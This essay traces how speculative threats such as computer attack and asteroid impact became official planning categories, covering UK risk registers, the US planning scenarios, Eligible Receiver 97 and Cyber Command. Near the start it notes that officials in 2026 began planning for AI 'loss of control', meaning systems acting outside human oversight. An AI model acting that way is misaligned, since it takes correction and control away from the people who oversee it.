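# How speculative threats become official planning categories in security bureaucracies

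## What makes a threat an official planning category

Governments prepare for emergencies by type, such as river flooding or an attack on the electricity grid. A type becomes a planning category when a government formally names it and decides who will study it, who will take charge if it happens, and what to buy or practise beforehand.

Some planning categories began as speculative threats, which are possible harms with no accepted precedent at the feared scale, so nobody can judge their likelihood from past cases alone. Small asteroids reach the Earth all the time, and people were breaking into computers long before any government had a plan for it, but no accepted case was as bad as the ones people feared. Computer attack, asteroid impact and engineered pandemics (outbreaks of a disease someone deliberately altered or built) all started out this way. Officials once dismissed them as far-fetched,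 and governments now have offices, budgets and response plans for all three. In 2026 British and American officials began writing a newer threat into their planning documents: loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction or oversight and people cannot readily correct them.

### Why officials dismiss a threat

An official who dismisses a threat may mean that it has no precedent, that no department is responsible for it, or that it is embarrassing to discuss. People tend to confuse these objections, but only the lack of precedent bears on whether the danger is real.

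Lack of precedent can be a respectable reason to leave a threat out of official plans. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published part of the method behind Britain's classified risk assessment, including the grounds on which officials may exclude a risk. One ground is that "there is not enough evidence to be able to assess it." Planners need some rule like this because they cannot afford to prepare for everything imaginable. However, thin evidence does not show whether a danger is small or very large.

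Under the same method, a threat can be left out because no department is responsible for it. Departments and agencies propose new risks and must supply a rationale with references to original sources. If a threat falls between departments, writing that proposal is nobody's job. Astronomers study asteroids, for example, but the agencies that would evacuate a city before an impact do not employ astronomers.

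Embarrassment is harder to document, since people rarely put it in writing. *National Disaster Planning Slowed by Inadequate Interagency Process* (Mayer and Carafano, 2007) offers a glimpse of it. In the months before Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, the Homeland Security Council, a White House body, launched a series of cabinet-level exercises. The scenarios included two nearly simultaneous nuclear explosions, followed by a Category 5 hurricane in the east of the country and a magnitude 8.0 earthquake in the west. One senior official took to calling them the "Book of Revelations". Mayer and Carafano also thought the exercises were a waste of time, because the lessons were either obvious or too expensive for any president to act on. Ridicule and sound objections often appear together like this, and an outsider can have trouble telling which one shaped officials' response.

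These obstacles call for different remedies. Better evidence can address the objection that a threat has no precedent, and a reorganisation can create a department to handle it. Neither does much about ridicule, which is one reason theories of agenda-setting (how an issue gets officials' attention) give so much weight to sudden events and well-placed advocates.

### Five tests of adoption

Governments take up threats by degrees, and it helps to check five things separately:

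- Listed: officials name the threat in a register or a set of scenarios.
- Assessed: someone has estimated how likely it is and how much harm it would do.
- Owned: a named department or office, the threat's owner, is formally responsible for it.
- Rehearsed: officials have held an exercise on it, either as a discussion around a table or as a staged attack on real systems.
- Funded: there is money for preparing against it.

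Flooding in England passes all five tests. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) lists tidal, river and surface-water floods separately. It rates each at 4 out of 5 for impact and puts the chance of the planners' severe scenario happening within five years at 1 to 5 percent. For river flooding, that scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. The Environment Agency estimates that 6.3 million properties in England are at risk of flooding.

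Under the general rule set out in the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the department that handles a subject from day to day also owns its serious risks, which means it must identify them and ensure that planning, response and recovery arrangements exist. For floods in England, that department is Defra, the environment department. In March 2011, ministers, councils and emergency services across England and Wales spent a week rehearsing for severe flooding in Exercise Watermark. In 2020, the government committed £5.2 billion to flood and coastal defences in England over six years.

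The tests measure how far a government has taken up a threat in its planning, so flooding can pass all of them even if England's flood defences are inadequate.

A threat can also pass one test and fail the rest, because the tests require very different things. Listing takes a few pages of text. Assessment takes analysts and data, and ownership means some department will get the blame. An exercise takes days of senior people's time and may show the press and the legislature exactly what is wrong. Mayer and Carafano suspected that some American agencies held back to avoid that exposure. Funding requires taking money from something else.

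American disaster planning in the 2000s provides good evidence of this gap. In *National Preparedness* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and its partners had completed 42 of the 50 policies that set out broad roles. But 49 of the 72 plans for carrying out those policies were still incomplete, including several for catastrophes, so officials could not fully test their roles in exercises. A threat also need not meet the tests for an official category in order. In cabinet-level exercises before Hurricane Katrina, officials rehearsed catastrophes that nobody then paid to prepare for. Mayer and Carafano give the example of an exercise that shows a need for 20,000 extra beds for burn victims, with staff and supplies.

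### How Britain makes its National Risk Register

Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. The government first published a register in 2008, but the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) was the first edition to adopt the classified document's structure and method. Officials still withhold some sensitive material and plot certain security risks only as the average of a group.

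The process starts with screening proposed risks. The edition of the method that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released looked two years ahead. Under it, a risk could qualify if there was evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of the event in the next year, or if there was credible evidence that someone had both the intent and the capability to carry out an attack and that Britain was vulnerable to it. (The document misprints 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001 percent; it is 0.001 percent.) A cross-government steering group then asked whether the risk had consequences that no existing entry covered, and whether it was much more likely than entries with similar consequences. Risks that fell short went onto a list of "risks under review" for officials to look at again later.

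Next, the owner writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is a severe but plausible version of the risk that leaves out highly unlikely variations. Planners use it to decide how much preparation is enough, not as a forecast. It is partly meant to keep comparisons fair, since otherwise one department might submit its worst case and another its best.

The owner then scores the scenario for likelihood and impact. For accidents and natural hazards, likelihood means the chance that the scenario occurs at least once in five years, which owners estimate from data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious risks, such as terrorism and computer attack, the period is two years, because such threats change faster. Here analysts weigh an attacker's intent and capability against the vulnerability of the target, and turn the three into one percentage. Impact covers seven dimensions: human welfare,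 behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Owners score each from 0 to 5, and the scores combine into one. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives the bands for likelihood and examples of those for impact:

| Score | Likelihood within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
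| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

The likelihood and impact scales are logarithmic, with each step in likelihood or deaths about five times the one before. Panels of outside and government experts challenge the scores, and officials then plot each risk on a grid of likelihood against impact.

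The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, contains 95 risks, up from 89 in the 2025 edition. Of these, 87 are standalone risks and eight are linked scenarios. The new entries include cyber attacks on water infrastructure, failures of data infrastructure and interference in democracy. But *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from BCI, a professional body for business continuity, reports that only just over 40 percent of organisations use national or industry registers to look for emerging threats. Just 3.4 percent of the practitioners surveyed named pandemics or similar disease as a top concern for the next five to ten years, although the official grid places a pandemic among the most serious risks.

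The register covers only acute risks, discrete emergencies such as a fire, a flood or an attack. Chronic risks are long-running pressures that wear down the economy, security or way of life. Earlier editions of the classified assessment tried to fit both into one scheme by having risk owners describe a chronic risk as an increase over some period. Officials dropped chronic risks from the 2023 register, saying these risks needed their own process. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) was the first separate assessment, and its 26 risks, grouped under seven themes, include climate change, antimicrobial resistance and AI.

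An acute risk gets a worst-case scenario, a place on the grid and an emergency plan, while a chronic risk is mostly handled through policy. Since 2026, owners of acute risks have also had to show how chronic risks make their emergencies more likely or more severe, which narrows the gap somewhat. But a threat that might develop slowly for years and then suddenly become an emergency fits neither category well.

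### The fifteen American scenarios

After the September 2001 attacks, the US Homeland Security Council began drawing up a common set of disaster scenarios, and it reached the "final draft" in March 2006, according to Rick Mathews in Domestic Preparedness' *National Pandemic Planning*. The *National Planning Scenarios* (2006) contains fifteen scenarios. Twelve are attacks: a 10-kiloton nuclear bomb, a radiological device, conventional explosives, four kinds of chemical attack, anthrax, plague, contaminated food, foot-and-mouth disease in livestock, and a computer attack. The other three are an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic.

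The drafters chose these fifteen because they wanted the smallest set of credible scenarios that would cover the range of things responders might have to do, such as treating mass casualties or sheltering displaced people. They did not rank the scenarios by probability. They planned to identify and build the capabilities the scenarios had in common. They also stated that the intelligence agencies knew of no specific, credible plan for any such attack. Under a British-style filter, they would have needed evidence of such a plan, or a probability, before including the scenario.

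Of the three threats whose histories follow, only computer attack was on the list, as the last scenario, number 15. In it, an adversary spends about two years quietly gathering several hundred thousand hijacked computers, wears out internet companies' staff with attacks at two in the morning, and then knocks out major internet services. The drafters expected losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with hundreds of billions for the nuclear bomb, and no direct casualties. They mostly feared that the public would lose confidence in the internet.

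The list omitted asteroid impact. As an article in Domestic Preparedness pointed out, it also had no scenario in which a genetically modified or bioengineered agent sets off a viral pandemic. The closest were scenario 3, a pandemic caused by a natural strain of influenza, and scenario 4, in which terrorists release plague, an old disease. Even the natural pandemic was mild. Brookings' *Homeland Security Planning Scenarios and Summary Descriptions* (2016) gives its projected toll as 87,000 deaths, while the federal government's own influenza plan of 2006 gave a range of 200,000 to 2 million in the United States. Inclusion on the list evidently did not guarantee that a threat was assessed well.

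Critics of the scenarios disagreed about how severe the imagined disasters should be. After Katrina, the White House complained that the scenarios "do not fully anticipate some of the worst disaster scenarios" and wanted harder ones. Mayer and Carafano wanted more realistic ones, because a city learns nothing about the particular gaps in its own response from an exercise that overwhelms everybody. Both had a point, but a single list of scenarios was unlikely to satisfy both.

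Being on the list did not ensure that a scenario met the other tests. Magnuson's *Unprepared for the worst* reports that Paul McHale, the Pentagon official in charge of homeland defence, told an industry breakfast that drawing up lists was not the same as being prepared. Agencies put their effort into hurricanes and pandemics, where the White House was pushing. The Department of Homeland Security tried to reduce the work by grouping the fifteen scenarios into eight sets, but other agencies still complained, and the Obama White House then paused the effort, according to *Preparation means planning ahead of time*, an opinion column by Carafano, a critic of that decision.

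### Why likelihood scales suit unprecedented events badly

The British method requires a probability that the historical record cannot supply for a speculative threat. Suppose an event has never happened in fifty years of good records and its chance is the same every year. With 95 percent confidence, an analyst can rule out only those annual rates that would produce fifty quiet years less than one time in twenty. The highest remaining rate, p, satisfies (1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p is about 6 percent a year, or about 26 percent over five years, which earns a score of 5. The lowest remaining rate is zero, which earns a score of 1. The record is therefore consistent with every score on the scale. To establish a score of 1 from quiet years alone, the analyst would need about 7,500 of them. For a threat that depends on technology, the chance also changes from year to year, so even a long record would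 mislead.

Anyone who wants a score must therefore calculate it from physics, stage the attack, or infer it from what an attacker wants and can do. The British rules allow such inference for malicious threats but not for accidents without precedent.

The scales also give very different risks the same scores at the unlikely, severe end, where speculative threats fall. Suppose two scenarios each have one chance in a thousand of happening within five years, and one would kill 2,000 people and the other 2 million. Multiplying chance by deaths gives 2 for the smaller disaster and 2,000 for the larger, yet both score 1 for likelihood and 5 for deaths. The method that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released allowed for this problem by having officials judge whether to write a specific plan for a severe but unlikely risk or rely on a general one. That is sensible, but it leaves the decision to the same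 people who may find the subject embarrassing.

The short horizon is also a problem because a danger that is negligible for the next five years but serious in ten will score low now, while there is still time to build an office to deal with it.

Precedent shapes the planning scenario even for a threat that everybody accepts. Pandemics had long been near the top of the British list, but until 2023 planners based the worst case on an illness like influenza. They assumed that a flu plan would largely work for any other disease that spreads through the air. Covid-19, caused by a coronavirus, tested that assumption. The Cabinet Office has since widened the scenario to cover all five routes of transmission, and the 2026 version assumes an unknown pathogen that causes illness in up to half the population.

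British officials concede that no assessment will catch every risk, so they prepare for consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties or the loss of power. This is a reasonable way to handle surprises, since emergency shelters work much the same way after an asteroid strike as after an earthquake. But finding an asteroid years ahead and pushing it off course takes telescopes and spacecraft that no general emergency plan would call for, so somebody has to argue for those specifically.

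## Computer attack: a threat proved by staged and real intrusions

The earliest advocate of preparing for computer attack was Willis Ware, the head of computer science at RAND, a think tank funded by the US Air Force. In the 1960s, organisations were starting to let many people use one expensive computer at once, often over telephone lines. In *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, Ware (1967) warned a conference in Atlantic City that these shared machines could leak one user's information to another. He listed the weak points, from wiring and software to operators, maintenance engineers and "the ingenious user". He reasoned that because spies were already after military secrets and the armed forces now kept secrets in computers, attempts to break in "must be anticipated".

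Ware had no break-in to cite. He told the session that it would assume the problem of spying on shared computers existed "at least in principle if not in fact", and would not debate whether anyone was doing it. He also admitted that nobody could know beforehand how dangerous a given weakness was.

The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, was then about to build the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. The journalist Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), excerpted by Barnes & Noble, describes how Lawrence Roberts, the network's chief scientist, responded by begging his superior not to impose a security requirement. Roberts compared it to telling the Wright brothers that their first aeroplane had to carry twenty passengers for fifty miles, and he thought the Russians would need decades to build anything similar. Kaplan thinks Roberts was right about the Russians, but Americans spent those decades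 building vast networks with no provision for security.

Other defence officials wanted an answer sooner, and in June 1967 one of them asked ARPA to set up a task force on protecting secrets in shared computers. Ware chaired it, and its members came from industry, universities, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes. Roberts joined the steering group. The task force's report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), explained that security gets harder as users connect from a distance and gain more freedom to write their own programs. According to a note at the front, the report contained nothing that a well-stocked technical library lacked. The Pentagon classified it anyway, because government people had helped to write it and readers might take it for official policy. In a later note on the report, Ware (2000)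 recalled that it stayed classified for nine years and credited it with having "launched computer security within the DoD" (Department of Defense).

The idea also had advocates inside the Air Force and the NSA. In an early article that a service journal later reprinted as Schell (2013), Roger Schell told Air Force commanders that they had to understand how a computer can fail. At the NSA, according to Kaplan, a few analysts concluded from their own success in spying on the Soviet Union that "anything we're doing to them, they can do to us." Around 1980 the agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, set up a Computer Security Center under George Cotter, one of its leading code-breakers. Many at the NSA doubted that the Soviets were capable of such spying. Managers were also reluctant to repair flaws in widely used equipment because the NSA's own spies relied on those flaws abroad.

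### WarGames and the directive of 1984

On 4 June 1983, President Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David. In the film, a teenager unknowingly breaks into the main computer at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, and almost starts a nuclear war. The screenwriters had asked Ware whether this was plausible. He told them it was, because officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left connections open. One of the writers, Lawrence Lasker, had known the Reagans since childhood and told MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies* that he arranged the screening through Nancy Reagan. Ware's warning thus reached a president through the film, sixteen years after he gave it.

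The following Wednesday, Reagan interrupted a White House meeting about nuclear missiles to recount the plot, while some of the legislators suppressed smiles. He asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey's staff put the question to Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defence who had worked at the NSA. A week later, Vessey told Reagan that "the problem is much worse than you think." In Kaplan's telling, Reagan's question set off fifteen months of memos and studies, which ended in September 1984 with National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145).

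Government papers suggest that the directive also had earlier origins. A CIA routing sheet accompanying an early draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), describes the work as a revision of a 1977 telecommunications directive from the Carter administration. A small group first met on 29 August 1983 and worked from a text that the NSA had prepared. The CIA official who filled in the sheet noted that adding computers changed the directive's scope significantly and that the NSA's role was "controversial". Neither paper mentions the film. This doesn't refute Kaplan, since the group met less than three months after Reagan's question and officials had little reason to record what he had been watching. But there was already a policy to revise and an agency eager to revise it, so the film probably sped up or broadened the work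 more than it started it.

Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the screening, told MEL Magazine that Reagan watched films for entertainment and that they did not shape his policy on the Soviet Union or nuclear weapons, though he accepted that this film stayed on the president's mind. Its influence on Congress is clearer. Committees working on the first federal law against hacking watched clips of the film in their hearings, according to Kevin Bankston, a privacy lawyer.

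U.S. Cyber Command, which now runs American military operations in computer networks, gives another version in its short history *CYBER 101* (2022). *CYBER 101* says the Pentagon's answer to Reagan was yes, because something "eerily similar" had already happened in 1979. It does not identify the event, which may be the false alarm of November 1979, when test data at NORAD appeared on warning screens as a Soviet missile attack. That alarm came from a malfunction, not a break-in. Both *CYBER 101* and the command's longer history, *Our History*, leave out NSDD-145 and describe a fairly smooth progression from early concern to growing capability. The fate of that 1984 directive instead supports Kaplan's account, in which officials took up the problem, dropped it and were then shocked by it again.

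The final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), said that foreign nations were already exploiting electronic systems extensively and that terrorists and criminals could too. It set up a steering group under the national security adviser and a committee under Latham's office. It also made the NSA's director "national manager", with authority to test government systems, approve security standards and review spending.

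The directive's text is narrower than Kaplan's account, which says it put the NSA in charge of securing every computer server and network in the United States. Private companies were only to be encouraged, advised and sometimes assisted, and the NSA could not examine another department's facilities without permission from that department's head. An undated White House draft had called for protecting "the Nation's" systems, but the final version narrowed this to "the government's".

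The directive still covered sensitive information that was not classified, so it gave the NSA, a secretive military agency, a say over civilian departments. GAO, Congress's auditor, called the directive a positive step in its testimony, *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985). Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman known for defending civil liberties, disagreed. He wrote a bill to deny the NSA this power, and Congress passed it. A later White House directive covered only national security systems. The Commerce Department came to issue the standards for other federal computers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Computer Security* explains.

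By the five tests, NSDD-145 listed the threat, ordered assessments of it and gave it a partial owner. The national manager set standards, but nobody was assigned to take command during an attack, and the directive required no exercise that would have revealed the gap. According to Kaplan, the issue then disappeared from high-level politics for about a dozen years. When it returned under President Clinton, senior officials had forgotten the directive or had never heard of it.

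### Eligible Receiver 97

By the mid-1990s the Pentagon ran much of its routine business over networks that it shared with millions of strangers. Warner's *US Cyber Command's First Decade* describes warnings about this from several expert groups. In 1995, a RAND tabletop exercise suggested that even a country with much weaker armed forces could attack American pipelines and electricity grids through their computers. In 1996, the Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, described a "tunnel of vulnerability", and congressional auditors issued their own warning.

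Written warnings had little effect on the generals. Slate's *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military* (2016), another excerpt from Kaplan's book, describes technicians who kept detecting intrusions into military networks and had found ways to counter them, while "few senior officers took notice or cared." The Joint Staff, which serves the country's top military officers, held a yearly exercise called Eligible Receiver. To show the officers the threat, NSA director Kenneth Minihan proposed that the next exercise include a real attack on the military's live networks.

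The exercise took place in June 1997. Unplugged and Totally Uncut (2016), a blog that reposted an article on Kaplan's book, puts the attacking team at 25 NSA staff. Navy captain Michael Sare led them. Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, pieced together the rest from records the Pentagon released. The attackers played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to make Washington change its policies. They could use only off-the-shelf equipment and tools commonly available on the internet. Officials from several agencies played the defenders.

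The scenario opened with attacks on electricity and emergency telephone lines in eight American cities. The team then attacked military telephone, fax and computer networks, first at Pacific Command and then at the Pentagon. Martelle found that the exercise also included physical attacks, which earlier accounts had missed. People playing North Korean special forces hijacked a ship at sea, and the script included hostages at satellite tracking stations in Guam and Hawaii.

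The attackers won quickly. According to Kaplan's account, as reported in SC Media's *Book 'Dark Territory' chronicles how NSA hacked DoD command-control systems*, they were inside the National Military Command Center on the first day. Keith Abernethy, who chose the team's targets, says in a partly released Pentagon video that the defenders were "on the run by the third day" and that his side had used only about 30 percent of what it could have done. The same video describes the effect on American forces' command and control as significant. Kaplan also says the team took the Defense Department's entire network in four days, but the released papers do not establish that much.

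The evidence is also stronger for military targets than for civilian ones. The team actually entered military networks, but in the documents the attacks on power systems are scripted events. Martelle credits the team with showing that it could compromise civilian infrastructure too, but outsiders have much less evidence of this.

Much of the record is still secret. The briefing slides are heavily redacted, the video has been cut, and a Marine general's comments on the exercise's tactical and strategic focus are blacked out. Sare has filed requests for the documents' release and finds it "surprising" that they are still withheld after more than twenty years. The available record lists the team's successes, but without the missing pages outsiders can't tell how many systems the team failed to enter or how often the defenders noticed the intruders. The NSA also had an interest in the outcome,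 since it was both the attacker and a leading advocate for taking such attacks seriously.

### Solar Sunrise

A real intrusion soon removed most of the doubt. In February 1998, someone broke into computers at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington, and then at about a dozen other military sites. The Pentagon called it Solar Sunrise. Investigators first traced it to an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, which led to speculation that Iraq was behind it, according to a review of Kaplan's book reposted by Strategic Study India (2016). The United States was considering air strikes on Iraq at the time, so a wrong guess could have done serious harm.

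Within days, investigators found that the intruders were two teenagers from California (dianzzzz, *Cyber Security History*), coached by an Israeli teenager, Ehud Tenenbaum. The intruders had used a known flaw and had gone back to the machines to collect data.

Solar Sunrise was in some ways better evidence than the exercise, because nobody had arranged it to make a point and the attackers had none of the NSA's training. It also confirmed the Marine general's 1997 worry that defenders would find it hard to tell a crime from an attack by a foreign state, and therefore to know whether the police or the military should respond.

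### Why a task force became the owner

The Pentagon's last network task force, JTF-GNO, compiled an official history when it closed in 2010. According to this history, Eligible Receiver showed that "no one was in charge" of defending the department's networks, and eight months later, during Solar Sunrise, "once again no one took charge". A small Joint Staff cell handled serious incidents but could not cope with a fast-moving crisis.

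The obvious candidate was the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which supplies the military's networks and already had an operations centre working around the clock. But it was a support agency outside the chain of command, so it had little influence over the commanders whose systems it would have to defend. A combatant command, one of the large headquarters that direct American forces, could give orders, but the Pentagon would first have had to choose which one. The services' operations deputies wanted to expand an existing warfare centre in San Antonio, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2019), a research group at George Washington University.

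On 23 July 1998, the Joint Chiefs instead chose a joint task force, a temporary unit with staff from several services under one commander. It had a place in the chain of command, and being located with DISA near Washington let it use DISA's operations centre and stay close to senior leaders. Because the unit was temporary, the chiefs could also act before agreeing on a permanent owner.

By then the services no longer disputed that a response was needed, but they argued over who would control it. The Navy objected that the task force would automatically gain authority over the systems of any forces at a raised level of alert, and that the draft charter gave both of the top posts to Air Force officers. Officials also disagreed about how to include criminal investigators.

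The defence secretary approved the charter for Joint Task Force-Computer Network Defense on 4 December 1998. The task force began work on 30 December, with a planned staff of 24 under John Campbell, an Air Force general. This was 31 years after Ware's conference paper but only eighteen months after Eligible Receiver.

### From 24 people to Cyber Command

The Pentagon kept reorganising this small unit for the next twenty years. The histories differ by months on some dates, and the JTF-GNO history is not always reliable. It dates a Clinton directive on infrastructure to October 1997, seven months before he signed it.

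| From | Organisation | Placed under | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1998 | Joint Task Force-Computer Network Defense | Pentagon leadership, then Space Command | 24 planned |
| about 2000 | Joint Task Force-Computer Network Operations, which added attack | Space Command, then Strategic Command | over 100 by late 2002 |
| 2004 | Separate units for defence (JTF-GNO) and attack | Strategic Command | just over 500 posts combined in fiscal 2010 |
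| May 2010 | Cyber Command | Strategic Command | over 900 headquarters posts planned for fiscal 2012 |
| May 2018 | Cyber Command as a full combatant command | Defence secretary | about 5,000 people in its operational teams |

The last figure covers teams in the field, while the earlier ones mostly cover headquarters, so the growth is real but smaller than it looks.

In autumn 2008, malicious software spread through the Pentagon's networks. William Lynn, who became deputy defence secretary the next year, later disclosed that it had reached classified systems. Joint Task Force-Global Network Operations calls the episode "a wake-up call for the Department". It says it coordinated 64 commands, services and agencies to clean the networks before the software did harm or data were lost.

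The breach was probably not the only reason for creating Cyber Command. Warner writes that "modest operational successes" by the separate defence and attack units helped to convince Robert Gates, the defence secretary, in 2008 that one commander should lead both. Warner is Cyber Command's own historian, and JTF-GNO was describing its own greatest success, so each had some reason to prefer its version. Both accounts can be true, since a record of success made the merger look workable and the breach probably made it look urgent, but neither source shows how much weight Gates gave to each.

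Gates ordered the merger in June 2009, and Cyber Command began operating on 21 May 2010. Its first commander, Keith Alexander, had pressed for its creation and was also director of the NSA, and his successors have held both jobs too. The new command was short of people. Admiral Michael Rogers, who took over in 2014, told Congress that its builders had been "cutting manning to the bone" to get teams working quickly. In late 2012 the Pentagon had approved 133 teams with 6,187 posts, and they reached full strength in 2018. In May of that year Cyber Command, until then part of Strategic Command, became a separate combatant command, as Congress had authorised in 2016.

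For fiscal 2025, Congress gave the command about $2.7 billion, including $1.6 billion for operations, $1.0 billion for research and testing and $109.7 million for equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Kaplan reports that the command's annual budget grew from $2.7 billion to $7 billion in its first three years. His figures probably include other Pentagon spending on computer operations, so they are not evidence that the budget has since fallen.

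### What a staged intrusion proves

A successful staged attack proves that a system is vulnerable to people as skilled as the attackers. Eligible Receiver limited the tools the attackers could use, which made the result more worrying, but they were still NSA experts. Ordinary criminals might have failed with the same tools. Solar Sunrise removed much of this doubt, because two teenagers broke into military computers within a year of the exercise.

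Neither event showed what a hostile government wanted to do. The NSA team attacked under orders, and the teenagers were not trying to coerce anybody. An exercise also cannot show how often real attacks will happen, because its organisers choose the date. Minihan had heard that the attackers always succeeded in small-scale exercises. If every network fails, even a long run of exercises cannot help a commander work out which networks are in the most danger.

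British assessors estimate the likelihood of an attack from intent, capability and vulnerability. Eligible Receiver provided strong evidence of vulnerability and some evidence about capability. Evidence of intent had to come from real intrusions by more serious opponents. In 1998, Pentagon network administrators discovered a series of intrusions that became known as Moonlight Maze. According to Warner, Michael Vatis of the FBI told Congress the next year that intruders had taken large amounts of sensitive but unclassified information from government networks. This was good evidence that someone wanted to spy on the United States, but much weaker evidence that anyone wanted to shut down its power grid.

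The exercise persuaded officials anyway, because it showed the generals that strangers with ordinary tools could have been inside their own command centre. Ware had asked his audience to accept a problem in principle. After the 1997 exercise, the generals could no longer object that it had never happened.

### The "cyber Pearl Harbor" dispute

In 2012, Leon Panetta, then defence secretary, warned that coordinated attacks on American infrastructure "could be a cyber Pearl Harbor" that would "paralyze and shock the nation". Others had used the comparison since the 1990s. No computer attack on the United States has yet had effects on that scale, and sceptics reasonably question why officials keep predicting one. The country has had capable enemies throughout this period, and somebody should have tried such an attack by now if it were both easy and useful.

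The 29 years since Eligible Receiver have passed without the feared attack, which is some evidence that the risk is low, but weaker evidence than it seems. A run that short can rule out only high rates, in this case an annual chance above about 10 percent, and even 5 percent a year would be alarming.

One reply to the sceptics is that good defence prevented the disaster. JTF-GNO makes a similar claim about the 2008 software and about Conficker, a later outbreak that had negligible effects on military networks. The claim may be right, but it is hard to check whether an agency prevented something that did not happen.

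A better reply is that the attackers are waiting for a reason to attack. According to the Congressional Research Service, Lieutenant General William Hartman, then Cyber Command's acting head, told senators in 2025 that China had "persistent access" to critical American systems, which it could use to attack in a crisis. If a country is saving such an attack for a war, the lack of one in peacetime reveals little about what would happen in a war. But outsiders have to trust classified intelligence about China's intentions.

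Others reply that the harm arrives gradually, through theft and constant small intrusions. Much evidence supports this, and since 2018 Cyber Command has organised its work around continuous contact with opponents below the level of armed conflict. But those who argue this have to give up the comparison to Pearl Harbor. The case for planning never depended on that comparison. American officials included a computer attack in their 2006 planning scenarios without expecting it to kill anyone directly.

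Both sides gained new evidence in autumn 2026. In *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, Matthews describes a run of incidents that included a daylong Microsoft outage, a nationwide halt to flights, disruption at banks and a security incident involving JPMorgan Chase customers' data. American officials said they had no evidence that the wider series was coordinated or malicious. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division, called it "a mixture of attacks and outages" and expected more of the same for months or years. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, blamed a dilemma that AI has made worse, in which organisations either rush out repairs and risk breaking their own systems or delay and leave themselves open to attackers who use AI.

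These incidents show that computer failures can ground aircraft and disrupt banks across the country, so the kind of damage Panetta warned of is possible, but they do not show an enemy choosing to cause it. On this evidence, the sceptics are still right that the great surprise attack has not come, and Kaiser's forecast of frequent, muddled disruption looks better supported than Panetta's.

The government has nonetheless kept a category for catastrophic incidents. Its six-level scale for computer incidents runs from white to black, and black means an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives. A national response plan has existed since 2016. Under a draft update from December 2024, the FBI would lead the investigation, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would help the victims, and a coordinating group would direct the federal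 effort. Matthews still described that update as a draft in November 2026.

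## Asteroid impact: a threat with a calculated frequency

The NSA could persuade sceptical generals by staging a computer attack, but the people who wanted governments to prepare for an asteroid impact had no such demonstration. They used craters, telescopes and arithmetic to calculate roughly how often large impacts happen, which nobody could do for computer attacks. Even with this estimate, it took them about 35 years to get a government office devoted to the threat.

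The astronomer Fletcher Watson warned in 1941 that an asteroid a few miles wide could hit the Earth, according to *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998) by Clark Chapman, a planetary scientist who took part in much of what he describes. Few scientists gave the danger much thought until 1980, when the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues described a layer of clay rich in iridium, a metal that is rare on Earth but common in asteroids. They proposed that an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide had wiped out the dinosaurs and most other species some 66 million years ago. In the early 1990s geologists identified a buried crater of the right age in Mexico, and most scientists came to accept the theory.

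NASA took up the present-day danger at almost the same time, but Chapman found no evidence that the dinosaur research prompted it. In June 1980 some of the agency's outside advisers suggested studying the threat, and the following summer NASA held a workshop in Snowmass, Colorado, under the geologist Eugene Shoemaker. Some participants put the chance of an impact destroying civilisation at about 1 in 100,000 a year, but according to Chapman and Morrison's *Risk to Civilization*, they thought it could be as high as 1 in 3,000 or as low as 1 in 10 million.

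NASA never released the workshop's report. The participants had discussed using nuclear explosives against asteroids, and some people suspected the agency of suppressing the report for that reason. Chapman later interviewed Shoemaker and the NASA official responsible, and concluded that Shoemaker had taken on too much work and never finished it.

### From a near miss to an order from Congress

In 1989 a small asteroid, later named Asclepius, passed the Earth. NASA announced that the two would have collided if the asteroid had arrived six hours earlier, and newspapers around the world ran the story. Chapman says the claim was wrong because the two orbits do not quite cross, and that many asteroids pass much closer without anyone seeing them.

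Several people were ready to use the attention. Chapman and the astronomer David Morrison published a popular book that year setting out the main conclusions of the 1981 workshop. Morrison briefed about 25 congressional staff, and the professional society of American aerospace engineers lobbied for a better search. Terry Dawson, an aide to Congressman George Brown, then drafted instructions to NASA. In September 1990 the House science committee directed the agency to run two studies, one on finding asteroids much faster and one on destroying or diverting them.

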